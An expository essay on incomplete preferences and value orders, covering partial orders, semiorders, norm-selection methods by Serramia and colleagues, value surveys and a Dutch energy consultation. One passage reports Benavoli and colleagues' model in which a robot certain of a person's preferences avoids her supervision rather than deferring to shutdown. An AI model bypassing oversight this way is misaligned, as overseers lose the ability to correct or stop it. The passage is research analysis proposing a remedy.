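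Sen argued that a rational person needs only a maximal option, meaning one to which no other available option is preferred. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two haystacks, can't decide which is better, and starves. Either haystack was a maximal option, and starving was worse than both. A finite set of options always has at least one maximal member if strict preferences contain no cycle, so a partial order never rules out every option. Researchers who select norms for a society also work with partial orders over values, but they need further rules to turn such an order into a choice.

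Choosing freely among maximal options can look irrational to an observer. Suppose a person takes C when the alternative is L, and another time takes L when the alternative is C+. Both choices are permissible, but an observer who reads every choice as a strict preference will record C over L and L over C+. Since the person also prefers C+ to C, the recorded preferences form a cycle.

### One partial order, several complete ones

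Suppose someone ranks both freedom and safety above fairness but doesn't rank freedom and safety against each other. Two total orders fit this: freedom > safety > fairness, and safety > freedom > fairness. These orders agree only on the two comparisons she made.

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any partial order can be extended to a total order without reversing any of its rankings. For a finite list, you can do this by repeatedly removing a value that no remaining value outranks and writing it next in the order, choosing freely when several qualify. An unranked pair can go either way, so the comparisons shared by all the extensions are exactly those in the original partial order. The partial order on the three careers has three extensions, which place L above, between or below the two clarinet careers, and the only comparison they share is that C+ beats C.

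A partial order can therefore represent the rankings shared by all members of a committee, by several moral theories, or by the different ways one person might reasonably weigh her values. But it doesn't show how close they came to agreeing. If nine committee members put freedom above safety and one disagrees, the partial order leaves the pair unranked, just as it would if they split five to five.

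Utility functions, which assign a number to each option, can replace the total orders. One option then beats another only if it scores higher on every function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives an example with two functions. An act that scores 9.47 and 3.05 beats one that scores 7.25 and 1.79. A third act scores 9.1 and 8.88, slightly lower than the first act on one function and far higher on the other, so the two are unranked. The large gap on the second function doesn't make the third act better overall, because only the order of the scores within each function has meaning.

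The choice of rule matters when a compromise is available. Suppose policy A scores 10 for freedom and 0 for safety, policy B scores 0 for freedom and 10 for safety, and policy C, the compromise, scores 4 for both. Neither A nor B beats C on both values, so C is maximal. But C doesn't rank first on either value, so a rule that accepts only options ranked first by at least one function would exclude it. Benavoli and colleagues also consider this rule.

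### Differences too small to notice

Another way to explain the small-improvement case is to reject premise 4. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to model preferences when some differences are too small to detect, such as one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. In a semiorder, every option has a single hidden score, and a person prefers one option to another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Strict preference is still transitive, but indifference isn't.

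Suppose the threshold is 1 and the scores are 0 for C, 0.7 for L and 1.5 for C+. The person prefers C+ to C because their scores differ by more than 1, but notices no difference between L and either clarinet career. This produces the pattern in premises 1 to 3 from one complete scale, with no conflict of values.

Repeating the improvement can distinguish this explanation from incomparability. A second noticeable raise must lift the clarinet career above 2.5, which is more than 1 above L. Under any semiorder, two successive noticeable improvements are enough to make the improved option preferred. If the person prefers each of ten successive raises to the one before and still doesn't prefer the clarinet to the law, a fixed threshold can't be the reason. Andreou (2021), in *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*, considers versions in which the improvement is huge, which seem more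 promising evidence of incomparability.

A defender of thresholds could answer that the threshold is larger for unlike things, since two clarinet careers are easier to compare than a clarinet career and a legal one. This is plausible, but it means abandoning the idea of a single fixed limit on what people notice. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish the two causes and count only conflict between utility functions as proper incomparability.

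### How a series of choices can make things worse

Incomplete preferences face a version of the money pump. The person has the better-paid clarinet career, C+.

1. She may exchange C+ for L. The two are unranked, so the swap is permissible and she makes it.
2. She may exchange L for C. These are unranked too, so she makes this swap as well.

She now has the career she started with, at ten dollars less. She would pay a few dollars to get the raise back, and the series could then begin again. The same can happen with public policy. A council that can't rank freedom against safety might replace a curfew that exempts night workers with a scheme for hiring private guards, and later replace the guards with the same curfew, but with no exemption. If the exemption didn't reduce safety, the town has lost some freedom and gained nothing.

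Defenders of incompleteness point out that she does not have to make these swaps. The stamp collector with cyclic preferences wanted every exchange, while this person could have refused either one. That answer is only partly satisfying, because a theory of rational choice should arguably forbid a sure loss, not just allow people to avoid it.

A stronger reply adds the rule that she must never accept an option worse than one she has already given up. Having given up C+, she must refuse C. Critics object that her choice between L and C now depends on her past, although the careers are the same as they would be for someone who had never held C+. If she can foresee both offers, she can reach the same result by planning. Her possible final outcomes are C+, L and C, and C is not maximal among them, so she should reject any plan that ends in C. Planning protects her only if she sticks to her plan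 when the second offer arrives.

Another answer is that she can form a ranking by choosing, even if reflection gave her none. By giving up C+ for L, she may come to rank L above C+. Since C+ is better than C, she then has a reason to refuse C. This keeps her from ending up with C after giving up C+, but it adds a ranking where she had none, so over enough choices she would come to act on a complete order. The rule about past options is less restrictive. It excludes only what is worse than something she gave up, so she can still move to a teaching career that she can't rank against any of the others.

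### Cannot be compared, or not yet compared

A gap in a partial order may mean that the person has considered the pair and finds it impossible to rank, which Sen called assertive incompleteness, or that she has not ranked it yet, which he called tentative incompleteness. More time, information or questions may remove a tentative gap, but an assertive gap is the person's answer. Szpilrajn's theorem allows an analyst to fill both kinds. Filling a tentative gap can be a reasonable provisional guess, but filling an assertive gap attributes to the person a preference she has denied having.

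A list of rankings doesn't show why two values are left unranked, so researchers have to ask. Some experiments do this by letting people report that they cannot decide. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, notes that some machine-learning systems already let people express uncertainty or indifference about which of two actions is better. These systems treat the answer as a sign either that the person doesn't know or that the actions are about equally good. Eckersley argues that they sometimes need to allow for a third possibility, that the person is torn between aims that can't be traded off.

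### Should AI systems have complete orders?

Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as tools that help allocate medical care, should not pursue totally ordered objectives. He starts from results in population ethics by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that several plausible principles can't all hold under any total order of populations, because together they require a cycle. For example, one principle might put A above B, another B above C, and a third C above A. Leaving only the last pair unranked doesn't help, since transitivity still puts A above C. Eckersley proves that in any such cycle at least two of the pairs must be left unranked.

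Eckersley also considers spreading confidence over several total orders. Every total order violates at least one requirement in the cycle, so with n requirements, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. These probabilities give a system more to act on than an unranked pair does. With a partial order, a system that reaches an unranked pair can ask a person, search for a clearly better action, choose at random or do nothing, and Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal. In medicine, doing nothing may be worse than either treatment.

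Benavoli and colleagues focus on how AI systems learn what people want. In their model, a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the person's choices always match her preferences, the robot never does better by bypassing her. If her choices contain errors and the robot is certain about what she wants, deferring is never its best move.

Forcing a rational person to compare options can make her look error-prone. If she has two utility functions and must choose between acts that she can't compare, she may weigh the functions slightly differently each time and sometimes reverse her choice. A robot that treats these reversals as mistakes, and has no uncertainty about her preferences, will avoid her supervision. Letting her say that she can't compare the acts removes this problem. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between two answers without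 accepting "I cannot compare them". Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start".

The proof assumes that the robot is certain of the person's preferences. An uncertain robot may still do best to defer to someone who seems error-prone, depending on how uncertain it is and how large her errors seem. Benavoli and colleagues also want some conflicts settled, and they rank an instruction to shut down strictly above any task, however much the task would achieve.

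## From an order over values to a choice: selecting norms for a society

A council that ranks freedom above safety and safety above fairness still has to decide which rules to adopt. Most rules affect several values, some rules conflict, and the council can usually adopt more than one. Between 2018 and 2023, the computer scientist Marc Serramia and colleagues published several methods for this problem. Each method takes a list of candidate norms and an order over values, and finds the set of norms that best fits the order. The methods differ in how they define the best fit.

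### Weights from a partial order

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, treat a norm as a permission, obligation or prohibition addressed to a group of people. Their example is an airport border with five candidate norms: everyone may cross freely, everyone must register a passport, everyone must fill in a form, locals must fill in the form, and visitors must fill in the form. Free crossing conflicts with requiring everyone to register a passport or fill in a form. Registration and the form are substitutes, so adopting both would be redundant. Requiring the form from everyone also makes the separate norms for locals and visitors redundant. A set of norms is "sound" if it contains no conflicts and no redundancy.

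The choice among sound sets then takes four steps:

1. If two values tie, a coin toss puts one of them first.
2. Each value gets a utility, which is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the utilities of the values immediately below it.
3. The decision-maker rates each norm on each value, from −1 if the norm fully demotes the value to 1 if it fully promotes it. Multiplying each rate by the value's utility and adding up the results gives the norm's score.
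4. A solver finds the sound set with the highest total score.

The last step is a linear program with a variable xᵢ for each norm i, which equals 1 if the society adopts the norm and 0 if it doesn't. The solver maximises the sum of xᵢ × score(i), subject to constraints such as xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for any two incompatible norms. The full version also rewards sets that represent more of the proposed norms, penalises costly sets and caps the total cost at a budget.

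Suppose the society ranks free movement above safety, and each norm fully promotes one of these values and fully demotes the other. If safety has utility s, free movement has utility s + f, where f is a random number. Free crossing then scores (s + f) − s = f and each of the other norms scores −f, so free crossing alone is the best choice. The paper's answer is instead free crossing plus a form for either locals or visitors, but by its own formula that set scores f − f = 0.

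Even when the order leaves two values unranked, their utilities will almost never be equal, so one will count for more. The random numbers can also make one of the two more likely to come out ahead. Suppose freedom ranks above fairness, and safety is unranked against both. Freedom's utility includes fairness's random number as well as its own, while safety's includes only its own. If the numbers are drawn uniformly, freedom outweighs safety five times out of six. So even when the method is given a partial order, it uses a total order that can change from one run to the next.

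The tests measured how quickly a solver found the best set of norms, not whether people would endorse that set. On randomly generated problems with 1,000 norms, the median time was under 7 seconds. With 5,000 norms, it was 199 seconds when values played no part and 227 seconds when norms supported values at random. It fell to 191 seconds when 80 per cent of the norms supported the least preferred values, because the solver could discard those norms early. Real consultations are within this range, such as the one on the French website Parlement et Citoyens, which had gathered 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017.

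### From a ranking of values to a ranking of norm sets

Two years later, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, dropped the random numbers and the rates. The decision-maker says only which values each norm promotes. The values must form a ranking, with no unranked pairs. The method first ranks the norms, then the sets:

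1. Of two norms, the better one promotes more values from the top level of the ranking. If they are equal there, the next level decides, and so on. This rule, called lex-cel, comes from a 2019 paper by Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti.
2. Of two sets, the better one contains more norms from the top level of the resulting norm ranking. If they are equal there, the next level decides. Serramia and his co-authors call this second rule anti-lex-cel.
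3. The society adopts the highest-ranked sound set.

The airport now has seven candidate norms. Free crossing promotes free movement and conflicts with the other six, which all promote safety. Those six are showing an identity card, showing a passport, passing a security check, and filling in a customs form, which can be required of everyone, only foreigners or only locals. If free movement ranks first, free crossing is the only norm chosen, because one norm from the top level beats any number from the level below. If safety ranks first, the winning set has three norms, which are one of the two documents, the security check and one of the forms. The paper lists only sets with a form for everyone, but a form for foreigners alone does equally well under the rule, since each counts as one norm that promotes safety.

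If the two values tie, all seven norms are on the same level and the larger set wins, so safety beats free movement by three norms to one. This result depends on how the norms were drafted, because the two sides would have tied if the document, the check and the form had been a single norm.

Ranking every set would be slow, because even seven norms make 128 sets. A linear program with suitable weights gives the same answer. A norm on the lowest level weighs 1, and a norm on any higher level weighs one more than the combined weight of all norms on lower levels. When free movement comes first, free crossing weighs 7 and each safety norm weighs 1. The paper proves that these weights always reproduce the ranking of sets, but it reports no experiments.

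They also criticise the 2018 rule for favouring values that many norms support. If free movement has weight 2 and safety weight 1, three safety norms score 3 and free crossing scores 2, so the safety norms win even though free movement ranks higher. But this comparison leaves out demotion, which the 2018 method included and the 2020 method does not. If free crossing fully demotes safety and each safety norm fully demotes free movement, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each safety norm scores 1 − 2 = −1, so free crossing wins under the 2018 rule too. The criticism holds when the lower-ranked norms demote the top value only slightly.

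The 2018 paper used a partial order (strictly a preorder, since it also allows ties), and the 2020 paper used a ranking. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) swaps the two by citing the 2020 paper first when it credits them with partial orders and rankings "respectively". *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) explains that the group moved to rankings because a partial order would force them to make arbitrary assumptions about unranked values.

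A longer account of the qualitative method, Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, proves that anti-lex-cel is the only way to get from a ranking of norms to a ranking of sets that meets four conditions:

- If one norm ranks above another, the set containing only the first ranks above the set containing only the second.
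- Renaming the norms changes nothing.
- If one set is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better.
- If one set is strictly better than another, it stays better when the other gains norms that rank below everything in the first set.

The third condition assumes that every candidate norm is worth having, so that more regulation is always better. The fourth assumes that the top level takes priority, so someone who thinks that many modest benefits can outweigh one important benefit should reject it. Serramia and colleagues say that their rule rewards excellence, and that a decision-maker who mainly wants to avoid bad choices would need a different one, such as the existing leximin rule, which compares the worst members of two sets first.

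Because the method ranks norms before it ranks sets, it can also favour the set that promotes the top value less. Suppose freedom ranks first, one norm promotes freedom and fairness, and ten others promote freedom alone. The first norm ranks above each of the ten, so the method prefers the set containing only that norm to the set containing all ten others.

### One order, three readings

Suppose a city ranks freedom above safety and safety above fairness, and must choose between two sets of norms for its centre at night. The open set lets bars and parks stay open until morning and bans random bag searches. The strict set closes them at midnight and permits the searches. The council scores each set from 0 to 10 on each value:

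| Norm set | Freedom | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Strict | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The same order supports three different verdicts:

- **Lexical priority.** The council compares the sets on freedom and looks at safety only if they are equal. The open set wins by 8 to 5.
- **Weights derived from ranks.** With weights of 3, 2 and 1, which the 2018 formula gives if every random number is replaced by 1, the open set scores 24 + 4 + 6 = 34 and the strict set 15 + 14 + 6 = 35. The strict set wins.
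- **Counting.** Each value gives one point to the set that does better on it. Freedom favours the open set, safety favours the strict set, and fairness favours neither, so the sets tie.

Lexical priority would still favour the open set if its freedom score were 5.1 and its safety score 0. Counting ignores both the order and the size of each difference. Weights reflect both, but the council never said that freedom matters one and a half times as much as safety. It also never said how many points on one scale equal a point on another, so Keeney's criticism of importance without amounts applies too. If the random numbers are restored and drawn uniformly, the open set wins in about 35 per cent of runs and the strict set in the rest, even though the council's priorities stay the same.

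### Rawls and the priority of liberty

The best-known lexical ordering in philosophy, in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), ranks principles of justice rather than values. The first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of speech and conscience, the right to vote and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The first principle takes priority, so a society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, not to make people richer, even if the poorest would gain most.

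Critics object that such an ordering lets trivial gains override large losses. Taken literally, it would require a country to prefer a slight extension of free speech to lifting millions of people out of poverty.

Rawls accepted that a lexical order could not be strictly correct in general, and he limited his own. It protects a short list of basic liberties, which leaves out others such as freedom of contract and the right to own factories. It applies fully only when a society is developed enough for people to exercise these basic liberties effectively. Before then, a society may restrict them if this is necessary to reach that stage. Rawls also thought a principle could come first only if people could satisfy it, because otherwise the later principles would never apply. In 1971 he still called for the most extensive liberties compatible with the same liberties for all, which sounds like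 something to maximise. After criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he changed this in 1982 to a "fully adequate" scheme of liberties.

A minimum requirement works differently from lexical priority over amounts. If the city required a freedom score of at least 5, both sets of norms would pass, so safety would decide and the strict set would win. Anti-lex-cel has no such threshold, so values at the top level keep their priority however much of them the society has already secured.

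### Measuring how far norms promote values

The 2018 method let decision-makers rate how far a norm promotes a value, but it didn't say where the rates should come from. In 2023, Serramia and colleagues derived them from judgements about actions. These take the same form as in Abia and colleagues' model, with one score for performing an action and one for not performing it. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference:

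promotion = (score for performing − score for not performing) / 2

A prohibition gets the same number as the obligation, with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the decision-maker sets the fraction.

Each value's weight is 1 plus the weights of all the levels below it, so three values in strict order weigh 4, 2 and 1. A set's score is the sum, over all its norms and all the values, of promotion times weight, and the best sound set is the one with the highest score. In the city example, the open set now wins with 32 + 4 + 6 = 42 against 20 + 14 + 6 = 40 for the strict set, whereas the strict set won under the weights 3, 2 and 1. The gap between the two formulas widens as values are added. With ten values in strict order, the top one weighs 10 times as much as the bottom one under the earlier formula and 512 times as much under this one. According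 to the paper, no single formula is correct, and the only requirement is that tied values get equal weights and preferred values get larger ones.

Its main example concerns litter. Civility ranks above timeliness, so their weights are 2 and 1, and only one of three norms can be adopted:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in one's way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
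| Must clean up all litter one sees | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first norm is selected. Lexical priority would select the second because it promotes civility slightly more, even though it takes people twice as much time. Measured degrees make this trade-off possible. The 2020 method could not represent it because it records only that a norm promotes civility, not how much.

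The paper also applies the method to 2017 survey data from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The values are religion and permissiveness, and the candidate norms permit or prohibit justified divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The method selects norms that permit both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibit both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of norms depends on a society's value system, including how people interpret each value. For instance, Swedes who consider religion important judged both actions more favourably than Albanians who do not.

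The order of the two values has little effect on these results. In five of the six decisions, religion and permissiveness support the same choice, so any positive weights would give the same result. The exception is adoption in the Czech Republic, which scores −0.09 for religion and 0.12 for permissiveness. The weighted total favours permission unless religion gets more than about 57 per cent of the weight.

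The weights in this application don't come from ranks either. Religion's weight is the share of respondents who call religion important, and its judgement of an action is the average answer those respondents gave about that action. Permissiveness gets the remaining share and the average answer of everyone else. Apart from the effect of missing answers, the two weighted averages add up to the average answer of the whole sample. The method therefore recommends permission whenever average opinion is above the midpoint of the scale, and a researcher could work that out without any data on values.

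The paper acknowledges that its approach is utilitarian and that people may be unable to put a number on how good a norm is for a value. It also takes the candidate norms and the society's value system as given, although finding a shared system among people who disagree is itself a problem.

*Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) uses labels instead of numbers for the degrees to which norms promote or demote values, and ranks the norms by a rule called multi-criteria lex-cel. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) presents the same rule for ranking any items by how far they satisfy several criteria.

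Researchers can also learn the weights from an agent's choices rather than from each value's place in a ranking. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a value system is a function that combines an option's scores on the separate values. If x and y are the scores on two values, the function 2x + y counts the first value twice as much as the second. Such a function need not apply the values in order of importance.

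## Rankings: a values survey and a Dutch energy consultation

Methods for selecting norms require an order over values as input. Researchers can ask people for this order or infer it from their choices. The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people directly, in a survey he first published in 1967. A group based at Delft University of Technology inferred rankings from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands.

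### Putting eighteen values in order

The Rokeach Value Survey consists of two lists of 18 values. One contains goals in life, such as freedom and equality, and the other contains ways of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious. According to WordDisk's *Rokeach Value Survey*, respondents are told to arrange each list in order "of importance to YOU, as guiding principles in YOUR life". They give each value its own place, so a finished list is a total order. They don't compare values across the two lists, so the survey as a whole produces a partial order that ranks only 306 of the 630 possible pairs.

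Each list can be ordered in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, and a complete ranking implies 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 comparisons. Respondents don't make all of them, because someone who has put honesty above ambition, and ambition above politeness, has no need to compare honesty with politeness. In the worst case, even the most efficient method of sorting 18 items needs at least 53 comparisons. The rest are inferred by assuming transitivity, so the survey can't detect a cycle, such as when the same respondent would have put politeness above honesty if asked to compare them directly.

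The format also makes the scores depend on one another. The ranks from 1 to 18 always add up to 171, so any 17 of a person's ranks determine the last one. Because the total never varies, the variance of each rank and its covariances with the other 17 add up to zero. If all the ranks have the same variance, each rank's correlations with the others add up to −1 and average −1/17, or about −0.06. Random rankings would produce the same average. The effect is larger in shorter lists, where the average is −1/4 for five values and −1 for two.

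Suppose a woman comes to care more about equality and no less about anything else. Equality rises from tenth place to fifth, and the five values it overtakes each drop one place. A researcher who looked only at one of those five could conclude that she now cares less about that value. Someone who cares strongly about all 18 values could also give the same ranking as someone who cares only mildly about all of them.

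Psychologists call scores with a fixed total "ipsative". Ordinary factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many answers, doesn't work properly on them because one score can always be calculated from the others.

### Why Schwartz preferred ratings

The Schwartz Value Survey, developed by Shalom Schwartz, asks people to rate values instead. It has 57 items, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). They first choose and rate the most important item, then the one they most oppose or care about least, and then the other 55. The score for each of Schwartz's ten basic values is the average rating of the items that belong to it.

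In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere list the advantages that Schwartz and others saw in ratings. Ratings are easier to give than ranks, have better statistical properties, and allow longer lists, since ranking 57 items would imply 1,596 comparisons. They can also record that a person rejects a value. A ranking would put a value she opposes in last place, where it would also put one she likes slightly less than the others.

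The drawback of ratings is that people tend to call almost everything important. Schwartz and Anat Bardi noted in 2001 that answers generally range from somewhat to very important. Some people also use the top of any scale more than others, so a rating of 6 may mean strong commitment from one person and routine approval from another. Schwartz's remedy is to adjust for each person's average rating. If a researcher does this by subtracting the average from every answer, each person's adjusted ratings add up to zero. Like ranks, they then have a fixed total and no longer show how much someone cares about values overall.

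### Ranking, rating and choosing the best and worst

In an experiment within the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, some respondents ranked 13 qualities that a child might have and others rated them. Two randomly selected groups chose the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the worst of those. This method forces ties, because it leaves the other seven qualities level in the middle of the ranking. A third group rated each quality on a five-point scale. Alwin and Krosnick used the data to compare the two methods in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), and *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, gives results for 973 parents.

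The rankings and ratings produced almost identical average orders, with a rank correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first and "acting like a child should" came last in both. But the relationships between qualities differed. In the rankings, a single dimension ran from self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgement, to conformity, such as obedience and good manners. In the ratings, self-direction and conformity were separate dimensions with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to also rate the other highly.

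Each format probably contributed to its own result. A parent who puts obedience among the top three has to leave out something else, which pushes the qualities towards opposite ends of a scale, while parents who rate everything "very important" push all the correlations up. *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, a follow-up that used data from 466 adults in the same survey, examines the idea that associations among values should be the same whatever the method, and the parents' answers are evidence against that idea.

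The report favours rankings because they were easier to predict from parents' backgrounds. Education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44 per cent of the variation in self-direction versus conformity when parents ranked the qualities, and 27 per cent when they rated them. This test gave rankings an advantage, because the researchers chose those characteristics on the basis of earlier studies that had used rankings and linked them to self-direction. The researchers also had to construct a comparable dimension for the ratings from the difference between the two factors.

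Other studies differ on which method is better. In 1980, Rankin and Grube found that ratings of Rokeach's values predicted other measures somewhat better, while rankings were slightly more stable over time. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) reported evidence in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid. The two methods give similar results for what a population cares about most, but less similar results for one person's priorities, mainly because a person can give several values the same rating.

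Ranking also takes longer than rating. Munson and McIntyre estimated in 1979 that it takes about three times as long. The psychologist Norman Feather pointed out that with rating, the easier task, people may put less effort into deciding which of two important values matters more.

Best–worst choice is meant to keep the trade-off while reducing the effort. Respondents see a few values at a time and pick the most and the least important. With five values, these two choices settle seven of the ten pairs, because the most important value ranks above the other four and the middle three rank above the least important. The three pairs among the middle values remain unsettled, but they can appear again in other sets.

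Lee and colleagues tested this method on an online panel in Western Australia, where 404 people made best–worst choices and 202 completed Schwartz's survey. The best–worst group saw 11 sets. In the main version, each of Schwartz's ten values appeared six times and each pair appeared together three times. A value's score was the number of times a person chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appeared.

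Benevolence came first and power last under both methods. In the ratings, universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36, while their best–worst scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The order recovered from the best–worst data had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory, compared with 0.73 for the ratings.

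The best–worst questionnaire was also 12 minutes shorter on average. Not all of the difference is due to the format, because this version used only three of Schwartz's items for each value and showed them together, while the other group rated all 57 items separately.

In tests against behaviour, best–worst choice did better than unadjusted ratings but only about as well as adjusted ones. The researchers asked how often people did 20 things, two for each value, and counted significant correlations between values and behaviours that belonged to other values. Unadjusted ratings produced 86, best–worst scores 28, and ratings adjusted for each person's average 20. Each best–worst set adds one point to one value and takes one from another, so if all the values appear equally often, a person's scores add up to zero. Like a ranking, the scores show which values matter more to someone than others,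 but not whether any of them matters much.

### Inferring a ranking from points and reasons

People who rank values in a survey don't have to give anything up, but the 1,376 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation had to divide 100 points among six energy policies, which 45 citizens had helped to develop. In the consultation, held in April and May 2020, the municipality asked residents what they found important for future decisions on energy policy. It wanted to involve them and avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met. After dividing their points, participants could explain in writing why they had supported each option, and 876 of them gave a total of 3,229 reasons.

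Four annotators read the reasons and agreed on 18 values that appeared in them. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) kept five of the most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. "Leadership" here means that someone takes charge of the energy system, and "self-determination" means that residents can make and carry out their own decisions about renewable energy. The researchers estimated each participant's ranking of these values instead of asking for it. Each ranking applies only to energy policy, since the same person may order the values differently in another context.

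The method starts with a table of values and options that is the same for everyone. A cell contains 1 if at least 20 of the reasons given for the option, across all participants, mention the value, and 0 otherwise. A person's score for a value is the total number of points she gave to options with a 1 for that value.

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, extended the work and gave an example in which a participant divides her points as 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0:

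| Option | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Residents do it themselves | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The market decides | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus on energy storage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
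| Become a major supplier to the Netherlands | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **100** | **90** | **80** | **80** | **70** |

Nature and landscape, for instance, scores 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. Cost-effectiveness scores highest, followed by nature. Leadership and cooperation tie for third, and self-determination comes last.

The tie-break uses the participant's written reasons. If she mentions cooperation in at least one reason and leadership in none, cooperation moves ahead. If she mentions both or neither, the tie stays.

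One cell can change the result considerably. The 2022 paper has a 1 for cooperation under large-scale generation, although only 17 reasons for that option mention cooperation and the threshold is 20. With that 1, cooperation would score 100 and tie for first place. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the 2022 table, but it calculates the example's scores from a copy that is adjusted for one participant and has a 0 in that cell. Liscio and colleagues put the 0 in the starting table. A threshold of 17 would have been as reasonable as one of 20, and it would have produced the 2022 table exactly.

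### When the points and the reasons disagree

When a participant's reasons don't fit the values that the table assigns to her choices, Siebert and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". On this view, someone who values privacy treats an action's effects on privacy as a reason for or against it when the subject comes up. They infer that if a value influenced a participant's choice, she will mention it when she explains that choice.

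They make two corrections to each person's copy of the table:

1. The first compares her reasons for different options. Suppose she supports the municipality's lead because of leadership, and local initiative because of self-determination. The table links both values to both options, so one reason suggests that leadership matters more and the other suggests the opposite. The method resolves this by deleting self-determination from the first option and leadership from the second.
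2. The second compares her reasons with the ranking estimated so far. If a reason mentions one value, and a value she never mentions ranks higher, the method deletes the higher-ranked value from the option that the reason supports.

The method then recalculates the scores. Suppose that the participant in the example gave only these two reasons and left her other points unexplained:

| Stage | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
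|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points alone | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| After the first correction | 100 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| After the second correction | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

Leadership and self-determination now tie for first place. The tie-break can't separate them because her reasons mention both. Cost-effectiveness has dropped from first place to third, although she never said it didn't matter.

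The method thus takes a participant's failure to mention a value as a sign that the value is irrelevant. Sometimes it is, but a participant may also leave out cost because she thinks it too obvious to mention or has only a minute to write. Scheffler's view is about what people value. It doesn't require them to list everything they care about in a text box, and it doesn't cover which of two values they put first. In an example from Siebert and colleagues, Alice cares about privacy but may put social recognition ahead of it when sharing a photo of her conference talk. If she mentioned both when explaining her choice, we would learn that she values both, but we might not learn which she puts first.

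The corrections only remove links. They turn ones in a participant's table into zeros, which reduces the average number of ones from 21 to about 16, according to Liscio and colleagues. Suppose a participant says she supports energy storage because of cooperation, but the table links storage to cost-effectiveness and not to cooperation. The method deletes the link to cost-effectiveness but doesn't add one to cooperation, so cooperation gets none of the points she gave to storage. Lera-Leri and colleagues instead describe the correction as also adding the missing link, which seems closer to what she meant.

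The printed algorithm for the second correction also omits a condition given in the explanation, that the deleted value must be one that no reason mentions. If a reason mentioned both cost-effectiveness and cooperation, and cost-effectiveness ranked higher, the algorithm would delete cost-effectiveness from the option, even though that value had just helped to justify the option.

### How well the estimates matched human judgement

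To test the rankings, Siebert and colleagues asked two people who knew the consultation to read participants' points and reasons, then compare pairs of values. For each pair, the evaluators could put either value first, call the two equal or answer "I do not know". They answered "I do not know" in 281 of their 1,047 comparisons, more than a quarter.

Both evaluators gave a definite answer about the same pair 269 times, and they agreed in 122 cases (45 per cent). Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers used the 122 agreed answers as their main standard. The full method, with both corrections and the tie-break, matched these answers 3.31 times as often as a ranking based on points alone. In Liscio and colleagues' version, which used the corrected table, the figure was 2.64.

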